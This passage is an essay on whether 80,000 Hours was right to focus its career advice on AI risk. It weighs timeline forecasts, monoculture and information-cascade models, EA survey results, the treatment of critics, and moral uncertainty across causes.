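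The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the 25 per cent by the 80 per cent gives an expert estimate of roughly one in five for AGI by 2039.

That looks bad for an adviser who thinks AGI is plausible by 2030, but the definition matters. An AI system could help someone build a weapon, or help a company seize power, long before it was a better lawyer, accountant and architect than almost every human. The panel also answered in April and May, and one of its forecasts was already becoming outdated. Experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. By 8 May, Anthropic's Mythos model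 had reached 3.1 hours.

People who follow AI research closely tend to give much earlier dates. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put it at 10 to 20 per cent. They used the term to mean AI improving itself until it is more competent than any human expert.

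Erdil mainly doubted whether AI systems can keep making large gains from a fixed stock of computer chips. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research itself is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. They also disagreed about how well powerful AI systems would treat people, and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

The two nevertheless agreed that society needs a serious plan under either estimate. A 10 per cent chance of something that large within three years is enough to justify substantial preparation, so Erdil's later median supports the critics less than it first appears to. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down. Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence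 by 2030. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, because people who expect dramatic changes have more reason to go on podcasts about them.

Recent AI progress has been faster than forecast, which suggests that, at least on speed, career advisers have not fallen for industry hype, as critics commonly complain. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion in July.

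More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formally validating the result could take several years. Company leaders were among the few who overestimated progress, usually by months. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

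This also gives the critics some support. Experts, superforecasters and the public all missed in the same direction, so asking more people would not have helped much. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks how individual forecasters changed their minds. Only Todd moved towards an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. They were reasonably reacting to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

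The record on speed also doesn't settle the other three questions. Someone who underestimated progress in mathematics may still have overestimated the danger, or how much good another safety researcher can do.

### Reputation and a promise to turn back

If AI progress slows down, 80,000 Hours could lose trust as well as the time its staff spent on AI. In the discussion of the 2025 announcement, Håkon Harnes asked whether the organisation had weighed the damage to its credibility if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative stage. Harnes thought a decade of advice on many causes had built valuable trust, and suggested a separate brand for AI careers to protect it.

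Arden, a member of staff, replied that the organisation was considering a second website but not a second organisation. A new organisation would take a lot of time to set up, and the staff thought the matter was urgent. They also believed a cause-neutral adviser should tell its readers which problems it finds most pressing. Arden accepted that slow progress in AI might hurt the organisation's reputation and impact, but said it would probably be better for the world.

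Messinger agreed that many people would have to "eat non-zero crow" if progress stalled, but did not want to hide what the staff believed in order to protect their reputation. Another commenter asked why nobody was counting the credit the organisation would get if it turned out to have identified the biggest cause early.

Arden's answer works well if AI stalls for good, because the organisation then looks foolish in a world that is safer than it feared. The answer is weaker if AI is merely late. Ord warns that after years without a transformation, people may dismiss AI risk altogether, and those who worked on it may have little influence when the danger does arrive. Harnes's separate brand would have given some protection in that case, because advice on other causes could have kept its own reputation.

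Another commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The commenter thought this would reassure people in other causes that the change was reversible.

In its announcement, 80,000 Hours said it would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it did not name any. It also warned that its threshold for changing course would be reasonably high. Publishing a list of these signs would make it harder to explain away each disappointment.

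Choosing the items would be difficult. Investment could collapse in a financial panic while research carried on, and models often pass benchmarks years early without putting many people out of work. Both suggested tests also measure only how fast AI is progressing. To cover the other ways of being wrong, a promise would need to say what evidence would show that advanced AI was easy to control, or that additional safety workers were achieving little. It would also be much less useful if, by 2030, nobody at the organisation knew enough about other causes to advise on them.

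### Spreading careers over several timelines

Todd's 2026 advice accounts for uncertain timing more than critics of a single bet on AI might expect. In the May interview, he described three scenarios. In the short one, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the medium one, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the slow one, current methods stop producing gains and progress levels off, possibly for several decades.

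Todd, interviewed by Qureshi (2026), does not think everyone should plan for the same scenario. The short scenario may be the most dangerous, because the world would have had the least time to prepare, and people with established careers can often help straight away. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by then, but ten years spent rising through government might make that student 10 or 100 times more useful. Todd therefore suggests that younger people generally aim for the medium scenario.

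The same forecast can lead people to different careers, as an example with invented numbers shows. In it, the short scenario has a 30 per cent chance and the medium one 40 per cent, and the same work is worth three times as much in the short scenario. The example leaves out the slow scenario, where everyone has decades to adjust. A graduate who can do 1 unit of good now, or 10 after training, expects 1.3 units from starting immediately and 4 from training. A senior official who can do 10 units now, or 12 after further training, expects 13 from starting immediately and 4.8 from training.

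Ord reaches a similar view with later dates, giving a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years away. With a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. Safety work is also more neglected now than it will be later, which favours acting quickly. Even so, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. Such options include founding a research field, writing a book and taking a PhD.

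This kind of planning makes a community's bets on timing less correlated, even when everyone accepts the same forecast. It doesn't help if AI turns out to be easy to control, because people preparing for 2028 and for 2035 would all be preparing for a danger that never came. It also works only if the community has people at different career stages. If most of those who follow the advice are students, most of them will end up betting on the early 2030s.

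## Whether the focus narrows thinking and silences dissent

A shared mistake does less damage if somebody notices it early. Some critics fear that the focus on AI is turning effective altruists into an epistemic monoculture, a group whose members share assumptions, sources and incentives so closely that mistakes go unchallenged.

Critics argue that an adviser that writes mostly about AI attracts people who already worry about AI. In their account, these newcomers know little about the alternatives, so they defer to people who have been around longer. Funders and employers mostly share the same view and reward those who agree. People who remain unconvinced get tired of arguing and leave. Those who stay notice that nearly everyone they respect puts AI first, and take this as further evidence that it should come first.

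### How agreement can grow without new evidence

Departures alone can bring a group close to consensus. Suppose 1,000 members are evenly split over whether AI should come first, and each year 20 per cent of the sceptics leave but only 5 per cent of the believers. After five years, about 387 believers and 164 sceptics remain. Support has risen from 50 to 70 per cent without anybody changing their mind, and a newcomer who assumes that five years of debate produced the 70 per cent will give it far too much weight.

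Deference can do similar harm. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes a game in which people take turns guessing whether a bag holds more red marbles or more blue ones. Each player draws three marbles in private and hears all the earlier guesses. Suppose the first three players guess red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. The first player must have drawn at least two reds, which at least cancels out the fourth player's draw, and the other two guesses add a little more evidence for red. The fourth player therefore guesses red, and so does everyone afterwards. Each of them has reasoned well, but the later guesses carry no new information. Economists call this an information cascade.

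The risk can be large. Suppose people choose in turn, seeing what others chose before them. Each person's own evidence points the right way 60 per cent of the time, and people break ties by following it. The group will then settle on the wrong answer 31 per cent of the time, however many people take part. If 101 people voted without knowing one another's views, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

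According to Zollman, laboratory versions of the game mostly confirm that groups waste information this way. Some players follow their own draw regardless, which helps everyone who comes after them.

Career advice differs from the game because 80,000 Hours publishes its reasons at length and readers can check them, whereas the players hear only guesses. A cascade is more likely among people who picked up the conclusion from friends or at a conference and never worked through the argument. They would do less harm if they told others both what they had concluded on their own and what they came to believe after hearing everyone else.

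Rewards for agreement make the problem worse. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models people who, other things being equal, prefer to act like their neighbours. Conformity generally made it harder for the community to agree on the truth, though the effects varied with who was connected to whom. *Challenging the Consensus* uses another model and finds that conformity and group size both make it much harder for a minority to spread a better solution. The minority does better if its members agree from the start. This gives some reason to think people in animal welfare or global health will be heard more easily if they keep their own organisations and meetings than if they are scattered through a movement that mostly works on AI.

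### Kitcher's chemists

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), explained why a community might want some of its members to act against the best available evidence. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork. All of them correctly think X-rays are more promising, so, being rational, they all use X-rays. But only model-building would reveal this structure, so they never find it.

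Kitcher gives each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of people, p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

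n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

Suppose there are 100 chemists, X-rays have a p of 0.6, model-building has a p of 0.3, and k is 0.05. The best split is 57 chemists on X-rays and 43 on model-building, even though X-rays are twice as promising. This split gives an 83 per cent chance of finding the structure, compared with 60 per cent if all 100 use X-rays. If each chemist contributed only a tenth as much, so that k was 0.005, all 100 should use X-rays.

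More surprisingly, Kitcher finds that selfish chemists may do better than high-minded ones. Suppose a prize goes to one of the chemists who used the successful method, each with an equal chance of winning. When many chemists use X-rays, each has a small chance of winning, so some will switch to model-building. With the numbers above, they stop switching when 72 are using X-rays, and the community has an 81 per cent chance of success, almost as high as with the ideal split.

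Effective altruism has no such prize. Nobody will know for decades, if ever, which cause was the best choice in 2026, so funders have to reward people for doing what looks promising now. If funders agree on what looks promising, altruists have a reason to crowd into the same work, unlike Kitcher's chemists, who had a reason to spread out.

Kitcher also describes how large communities can get stuck with their existing methods. Some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people use them, so a lone chemist gains nothing by switching, and no one switches. The head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole team at once. Similarly, one dissenting graduate would struggle to establish a neglected cause, but an adviser with 50 staff could assign five of them to investigate it.

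Kitcher's chemists only want somebody to find the structure, and they lose nothing if a colleague spends years on the wrong method. But when an altruist spends a career on the worse cause, people or animals go without help they could have had. Kitcher's argument is therefore a good reason to keep some people investigating other causes, but a much weaker reason to divide the whole workforce.

It also allows someone to work on an idea without believing it. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists seemed to have shown that continents could not move, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory that they did. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their work, even if du Toit was unreasonably confident. Likewise, 80,000 Hours could be sure that AI risk is the top priority and still pay someone to make the best case for a rival cause.

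### How a community stops looking

Kitcher shows why a community might want disagreement but says less about how its members can lose that disagreement by talking to each other. Zollman addressed this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), using a model devised by two economists.

In a hypothetical example, doctors choose between an old drug that works for 50 per cent of patients and a new one that works for 50.1 per cent. They know the old drug's success rate but think the new one's could be either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. The doctors then share their results with their contacts and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

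A doctor who is 55 per cent sure that a new drug is better than the old one, and then sees it work for only 468 of 1,000 patients, will become just under 49 per cent sure and go back to the old drug. Even if the new drug is better, results that bad occur about one time in fifty. If all the doctors see every result, the same unlucky batch can lead them all to abandon the new drug, and nobody then collects the evidence that would show it was better. In Zollman's simulations, doctors who shared results with only two neighbours were more likely to end up with the better drug than doctors who shared with everyone, although they took longer.

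Something similar happened in medicine. In 1954 an influential but flawed study persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. For decades they blamed ulcers on acid, until Warren and Marshall overturned that view in the 1980s.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values and found that in many cases the benefit of talking less disappeared. With six doctors and 1,000 patients each, the benefit shrank to about two percentage points when the new drug was better by one point, and to almost nothing when the drug was better by three. The benefit was greatest when the group was small, the drugs were nearly equal and each round produced little data. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the fully connected group still chose correctly 99.12 per cent of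 the time and took 20 rounds on average. The sparsely connected group was always right but needed 1,977 rounds.

Choosing between causes resembles the difficult cases in some respects, because few people research the question full time and useful results arrive slowly. A team can spend a year on AI safety, learn a great deal about AI, and still have little idea whether it has made a catastrophe less likely. But if 80,000 Hours is right that AI is far ahead of other causes, the model gives much less reason to worry. Critics can't use the model to settle the matter, because the size of AI's lead is in dispute. Rosenstock and colleagues make the same objection to using these models for practical advice, because a community would need to know how far apart its options are before it had finished comparing them.

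They do endorse one lesson that holds across the models, which is that a community does better if its members disagree for a while before they settle on an answer. Collecting more data or having some people test options that look inferior are better ways to maintain disagreement than cutting people off from one another. Funders could put most of their money into whatever looks best and set aside the rest for unpopular work. They might also hold a lottery among proposals that meet a basic standard, so that the reviewers' shared tastes matter less.

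Effective altruists are also less likely than the simulated doctors to get stuck in a mistake. News about AI will reach them whatever they work on, and researchers outside the movement will go on studying malaria and farmed animals. The work most likely to dwindle is comparing such different causes, which few people outside the movement attempt. So the decision by 80,000 Hours to largely stop investigating other careers is more worrying than the number of articles it publishes about AI.

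The best defence of that decision is that careful comparison takes time. Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's website programme, has written that shorter timelines leave less time for intellectual exploration and make it more important to act quickly, even when very uncertain. She thinks it is reasonable to be sad about that. But on this view, the belief that AGI is close is a reason not to spend time checking the other beliefs the ranking depends on.

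### What members of the movement believe

If effective altruism had already become a monoculture, its members should mostly agree about causes. The best evidence comes from the 2024 EA Survey, reported in Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025). About 1,850 people rated the main causes on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being a top priority.

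AI risk got the top rating from 35 per cent of respondents, global health and poverty from 30 per cent, animal welfare from 21 per cent and biosecurity from 15 per cent. People could give the top rating to more than one cause, so some of the 35 per cent may have rated other causes as highly as AI. About 70 per cent placed AI at or near the top, and about as many placed global health there. For every cause on the list, including climate change and mental health, at least half the respondents favoured giving it significant resources.

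Respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources. On average, they gave about 37 per cent to near-term work that helps people, 35 per cent to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), and 24 per cent to near-term work for animals. This suggests that, as a group, they were still interested in causes other than AI.

The answers also don't suggest that members were uniting around one philosophy. Support for AI risk as a cause rose between 2022 and 2024, while agreement with longtermism fell slightly and respondents remained split into two camps over it. Respondents tended to agree that they had learned a lot from members who favoured other causes.

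Some findings fit the charge. Self-reported engagement with the movement was the best predictor of someone's priorities. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 per cent of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term work that helps people. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. In an earlier *EA Survey* report, 47 per cent of highly engaged members put only a longtermist cause first and 13 per cent only a near-term one. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent. People who rated AI highly in 2024 were also more likely to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts.

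But highly engaged members also gave animal welfare higher ratings, so engagement does not simply push people towards AI. Even they would have given more than 60 per cent of resources to work outside the longtermist category.

### Persuasion or selection?

The survey asked people about their views and their engagement at the same time, so it cannot show how the two became linked. Suppose 100 people join the movement and 40 of them favour AI. If all 100 become highly engaged and 20 of the other 60 come to favour AI, then 60 per cent of the highly engaged favour it. The share is also 60 per cent if nobody changes their mind, but 30 of the 40 who favour AI become highly engaged and only 20 of the other 60 do.

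Causation could also run the other way. Getting a job in AI safety may lead someone to attend the movement's conferences and consider themselves highly engaged. Even if members do change their minds, the survey can't show whether the cause was a good argument or social pressure.

The number of years someone had spent in the movement made little difference once the researchers took engagement into account. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people drift towards AI just by staying in the movement, because they may also become more engaged over those years, and adjusting for engagement would then hide the effect of time.

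One way to look for selection is to ask members whether they would still have joined if the movement had supported different causes, as Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, did in a 2023 supplementary survey. The answers can identify people who came for one particular cause, but such a survey misses those who never joined because the movement's priorities put them off. A much better test would record newcomers' views when they arrive and follow them for several years, even if they leave.

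There is some evidence that people were pulling back before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. In a Rethink Priorities survey of members in December 2023 and January 2024, 39 per cent of respondents said they had become less engaged over the previous year, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Disagreement over causes was among the main complaints, and some respondents thought the movement overemphasised AI and other existential risks. Others were unhappy with its leaders, and the community was still recovering from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The figures therefore can't show how many people withdrew because of the emphasis on AI.

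All these surveys took place before the shift of March 2025. The 2024 answers show that effective altruists had not become a monoculture, but they can't show what the new strategy has done. Soon after the announcement, Koehler guessed that 80,000 Hours would bring somewhat fewer people into the movement than it otherwise would have, and thought its articles might put a little less emphasis on effective altruist ways of thinking. If newcomers now arrive with AI already in mind, the next few surveys should show a gap between them and people who joined earlier.

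### When a means replaces the end

In 2025 Matt Reardon, a writer on the EA Forum, argued that the movement was losing the habit of asking what does the most good. He thought people had adopted AI safety as a means of doing good but were starting to treat it as the goal. He read the 80,000 Hours strategy as a declaration that the analysis was finished and only the details of AI work remained.

He illustrated the change with a lightly fictionalised retreat. About 25 people attended, from a group that had once called itself an effective altruist group but had since taken a neutral name. Only three or four were vegetarian or vegan, whereas a few years earlier he would have expected about 70 per cent. When someone gave a talk about earning money to donate it, the audience responded much as people unfamiliar with the movement might. They asked whether governments should deal with the problem instead,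 and some seemed mildly offended.

Reardon also worried about how organisations present AI safety to attract talented people. He said the main introductory reading in a course by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before it reached the catastrophic risks. More than once he had met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone was concerned about existential risk. Organisations that moderate their message may hope to use their influence on the gravest dangers later, but by then many of their staff may be people who never cared about those dangers.

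Reardon's worry is in some ways the opposite of the monoculture charge, because he fears that too few of the new recruits think like effective altruists. In either case, fewer people would ask whether AI work is the best use of their time, or which AI work is worth doing. He suggested that people who work on AI regularly compare their projects with something as certain and terrible as factory farming, because a vague project would look much weaker beside it. He did not think the movement had reached a crisis, and he accepted that most of the compromises so far had been sensible.

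Koehler replied that she shared several of these worries but thought Reardon had misread the strategy. She argued that any organisation needs an intermediate goal. 80,000 Hours used to aim for career changes and now aims for people helping AGI go well, and it chose each goal because it seemed the best way to do good. Under the organisation's internal plan for the website, readers should learn how powerful AI may become, learn to think about impact in an effective altruist way, and then move into better jobs. Koehler expected this to make the site more complicated and lose some readers, but she thought it was worth it because people might otherwise take any job with "AI safety" in the title.

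She also denied that the analysis was finished. The chief executive, Niel Bowerman, had recently spent several weeks considering which AI danger most needed more people working on it. He and his colleagues had argued over AI-enabled coups, catastrophic misalignment and the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences. They had also discussed whether society has to get the treatment of such systems right before AI becomes extremely powerful, in case bad policies become permanent.

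Reardon was not persuaded. He thought it mattered whether an organisation leads with its method or its conclusion, and asked who would still teach the method if even 80,000 Hours led with the conclusion.

Koehler's examples are good evidence that the staff have not stopped thinking. Choosing between coups, misalignment and digital minds is difficult, and mistakes could waste many careers. But people can argue about these dangers for years without asking whether the next worker would do more good on any of them than on malaria or factory farming. Her reply therefore shows that staff still debate priorities within AI, but not that they still test whether AI should rank above other causes. She said she would love to see more research comparing causes, but her organisation is now less likely to do it.

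### Pressure on critics

The best-known complaint about the treatment of critics dates from 2021, when the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They wanted the field to draw on a wider range of values and better methods of assessing risk.

Cremer's forum post, also called *Democratising Risk* (2021), described how people responded to the paper before publication. The paper was on its 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Cremer and her co-author had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Many responded generously, but others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend funders. Cremer wrote that the pair had lost friends,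 collaborators and mentors over it. Several people had privately thanked the pair for saying things they would not dare to say themselves.

Cremer did not claim that any funder had threatened them, and said they didn't know whether the fears were justified. The funders who replied said the fears were unjustified. One wrote that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in his decisions. Another commenter said whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that financed much of the movement. The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, expressed interest in paying for critiques of popular ideas. William MacAskill said he was sorry about what they had gone through and offered to help fund more critical work. *Some benefits and risks of failure transparency* noted a lot of interest in criticism over the following months.

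These replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but fear can silence people even when it is unfounded. The senior scholars in Cremer's account were guessing at what funders wanted, but their guesses still created pressure. A junior researcher whose supervisor advises against publishing has little reason to test whether the supervisor is right.

Some readers thought the paper deserved its rough reception. A commenter called Rubi said most of the hostility arose because the paper attempted too much and often ignored obvious replies. Cremer answered that a critique of a whole approach had to be broad, and that the paper was meant to list open questions. Rubi's explanation could account for harsh comments on the argument, but not for reviewers' warnings about money.

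The same discussion shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. One anonymous user wrote that disagreeing openly would probably destroy their chances of getting a job or grant from effective altruist organisations. A moderator warned that user about several rude comments and added that moderation doesn't depend on which side someone takes. The user might well have seen the warning as proof of the complaint, while the moderator saw it as routine.

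In a later forum argument, a defender of the movement asked which other critics had suffered serious consequences. The critics replied that there would be few examples because frightened people don't publish. Both points are reasonable, so the lack of examples doesn't support either side. Funders could provide better evidence by reporting how often applicants who had published serious criticism won grants, compared with applicants of similar experience who had not. An anonymous survey could also measure how many researchers say they have dropped or softened work because of who might read it.

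The argument over the 2025 strategy is more encouraging, since 80,000 Hours staff answered their critics in public and conceded some points. Reardon criticised the organisation under his own name, and Koehler began her reply by agreeing with some of his criticism. But a student who hopes to work for one of these organisations would risk more by saying the same things than an established writer would.

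## Moral uncertainty and the single career

Better evidence and freer debate would settle only some of the disagreements between effective altruists. Two people can accept the same forecast about AI and still disagree about how much a hen's suffering matters, or whether people not yet born matter as much as people alive today. Someone who doesn't know which side is right is morally uncertain. Critics think this uncertainty gives a community another reason, besides the chance of being wrong about AI, not to put everyone to work on one cause.

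### Averaging over moral views

The simplest response is to act on whichever moral view seems most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) explains why this is a poor rule, and the objection is easy to adapt to careers. Suppose a graduate gives 60 per cent credence, or degree of belief, to a view that puts AI first, and 40 per cent to one that puts global health first. She then notices that the first view has two slightly different versions, and gives each 30 per cent. Both still favour AI, but the global health view is now the most likely single view. Under the rule she should switch to global health, even though the distinction between the two versions makes no practical difference and so should not change her career.

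The three philosophers recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness instead. Choiceworthiness is how strong the moral reasons for an option are if a given view is true. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, multiply its value under each view by the credence in that view, and add up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × c₁(A) + p₂ × c₂(A) + …

People already treat uncertainty about facts in roughly this way, and MacAskill and colleagues see no good reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. They imagine a woman who is unsure whether it is wrong to eat chicken, but can't tell whether her uncertainty is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences matter. It would be odd if she had to find out which it was before deciding whether to eat chicken.

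The problem arises when much more is at stake on one view than on another. Suppose the graduate gives 10 per cent credence to a view on which an AI career would do 1,000 units more good than her alternative, and 90 per cent to a view on which the alternative would do 10 units more. Choosing AI then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 units, and an expected loss of 0.9 × 10, or 9 units. She should therefore choose AI even though she thinks the view that favours it is probably false, unless her credence in that view falls below about 1 per cent.

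*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) points out that this problem, which philosophers call swamping, comes from one of the method's attractions. People wear seatbelts because a crash would be terrible, even though they don't expect one, and it seems right to take unlikely moral disasters seriously too. Makins suggests asking how much you would want an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. If the graduate would want the AI career only 50 units more, the case for it shrinks to 5 and she should turn it down. This leaves room for her own interests, but it also lets people escape a demanding morality by not caring much about it. An adviser with thousands of readers would find the approach hard to use, because those readers want different things.

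The figure of 1,000 is also harder to justify than it looks, because moral theories have no common unit of value. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who values human welfare at 10,000 and animal welfare at 1, and who then considers a view on which the two are equal. She could raise the value of animal welfare to 10,000 or lower the value of human welfare to 1. Both versions of the new view rank her options the same way, but only the first makes eating meat a grave moral risk. The philosophers think it reasonable to give both versions some credence. If she does, the high-stakes version will usually still dominate the average unless her credence in it is very small.

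### Tiny chances of enormous value

If a billion units of value are at stake, a credence of one in ten million is enough to outweigh a near-certain gain of 10 units. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for this pattern of reasoning, in which tiny chances of vast value decide the choice.

Infinite stakes are even worse, because they stop the method working at all. MacAskill and colleagues accept that a sensible person should give some credence to a view on which a given act is infinitely wrong and some to a view on which it is infinitely right, which leaves the act's expected choiceworthiness undefined. They reply that factual uncertainty raises the same difficulty, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. A solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty too, but they don't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory one.

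One common fix is to cap how much value anything can have. Oddly, the value of a decision then depends on how much good has already happened, because that determines how much room is left below the cap.

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that refusing to be fanatical has serious drawbacks. A simple version of the argument starts with a guaranteed benefit and offers a series of swaps. Each swap lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current value and makes the benefit ten times as large, so it looks well worth taking. After 1,000 swaps the chance of success is about one in 23,000, and further swaps can make it as small as anyone likes. To avoid this result, a person has to refuse a swap that looks just as good as the ones they accepted.

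In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney tested the case for longtermism using models in which the effects of an action become harder to predict over time. The case held up well for someone who simply maximises expected value, but under some plausible assumptions about the world it depended heavily on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. A longtermist therefore has to argue for more favourable assumptions or be willing to act on very small chances of success.

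### Does putting AI first require longtermism?

Zach Groff, the early critic of the 2025 strategy who posts as zdgroff, relied on this work by Tarsney and on related research by Rethink Priorities. Groff argued that putting existential risk first seems to require longtermism, and possibly fanaticism, and that a community should give some weight to causes that require neither. Groff thought rules of thumb deserved some weight too. Groff also noted that 80,000 Hours itself says factory farming may be humanity's greatest current moral mistake.

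Several commenters objected that people don't need a theory about the distant future to worry about being killed. One wrote that ordinary people come to understand that AI could kill their children and everyone they love. Another cited an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who prefers to talk about existential risk without mentioning longtermism because the danger to people alive now is alarming enough.

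Groff answered that Alexander was writing about how to persuade people, not how to choose between causes. Groff still thought that anyone comparing existential risk with animal welfare and global health needs longtermism to rank existential risk first. Another commenter similarly argued that people can care about extinction without longtermism, but probably need something like it to rank extinction above everything else. That commenter thought work on factory farming looked much more cost-effective in the near term, and that the best global health charities probably did too.

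Someone else doubted the point about global health, and suggested that spending a few billion dollars on campaigning for a pause in AI might delay extinction by a year, at a cost of about $1 for each year of life. With eight billion people alive, that is roughly right if extinction is otherwise certain and the campaign is sure to work. If the risk of extinction is 5 per cent and the campaign has a one-in-20 chance of working, the cost rises to $400 for each year of life.

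A rough calculation can extend the earlier comparison with global health to farmed animals, this time without counting anyone not yet born. Suppose the eight billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, so extinction would take away 320 billion years of life. Suppose also that 3,000 people work on AI risk for ten years at $100,000 a year each, or $3 billion in total.

The costs of the alternatives come from *Worldview Diversification* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He used the same figure as before, about $100, for a year of human life saved through malaria charities. He also estimated that cage-free campaigns could spare 200 hens from cages per dollar, and guessed that each hen would gain two years of life that was 25 per cent better. That comes to 100 hen-years per dollar. The table shows how much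 the AI workers would have to reduce the chance of extinction to match each alternative.

| Alternative use of $3 billion | Equivalent years of human life | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charities | 30 million | 0.009 percentage points |
| Hen campaigns, if a hen-year is worth 0.1% of a human year | 300 million | 0.09 points |
| Hen campaigns, at 1% | 3 billion | 0.9 points |
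| Hen campaigns, at 10% | 30 billion | 9 points |

Work on AI risk again compares well with global health. Cutting the risk by one chance in 10,000 is enough to match the malaria charities, and this comparison does not depend on longtermism.

Groff's case is much stronger on farmed animals. At 1 per cent, AI workers would have to remove nearly a third of the 3 per cent extinction risk that specialists estimated in the 2022 forecasting tournament to match the hen campaigns. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent was correct, removing the entire risk would not be enough.

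The hen figures make the campaigns look too good, though, because they are ten years old and nobody could have spent $3 billion at that rate. The calculation also leaves out AI catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Counting everyone likely to live in the coming century, not only people alive now, would roughly triple the stakes and cut each figure in the last column by two-thirds. In the forum discussion, an 80,000 Hours staff member similarly thought the risks from AI were high enough to justify putting them first without fanaticism, though this might mean caring to some extent about future people.

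The odds also depend on whether we consider one person or the whole community. If 3,000 people together reduce the risk by one percentage point, each accounts for about a 1 in 300,000 chance of making the difference. Anyone who refuses to act on such odds would, to be consistent, also have to stop voting. The community's chance is 1 in 100, and hardly anyone would call it fanatical to act on that. The charge of fanaticism fits better when most of the expected value comes from trillions of people who will probably never exist.

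Groff called the staff's argument reasonable but disagreed with it. Groff thought the case for AI could plausibly require fanaticism, and that this was reason enough for an organisation that started with a general purpose not to give AI overwhelming priority.

### Sharing resources between worldviews

Foundations face the same uncertainty when they give away money. Karnofsky proposed worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources, though not necessarily equal shares, behind each worldview that seems highly plausible. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, moral and factual, that favour a certain kind of giving.

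Karnofsky's main argument for spreading money across worldviews depends on diminishing returns. He guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like farmed animal welfare or AI risk might achieve only twice as much. Suppose a foundation has ten units of money and ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as each of the others. If it puts one unit into each, it does 5 + 9, or 14, units of good. If it puts all ten units into the best, it does 2 × 5, or 10. Concentrating does more good only when the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument works only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value.

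That makes it weak against anyone who thinks AI is hundreds of times more important than the alternatives. Karnofsky answers that he is unsure about the whole method of calculating expected value, so he tends to treat plausible worldviews as roughly comparable regardless of the results. This is more a judgement than an argument, but it is common among people who have seen a clever calculation go wrong.

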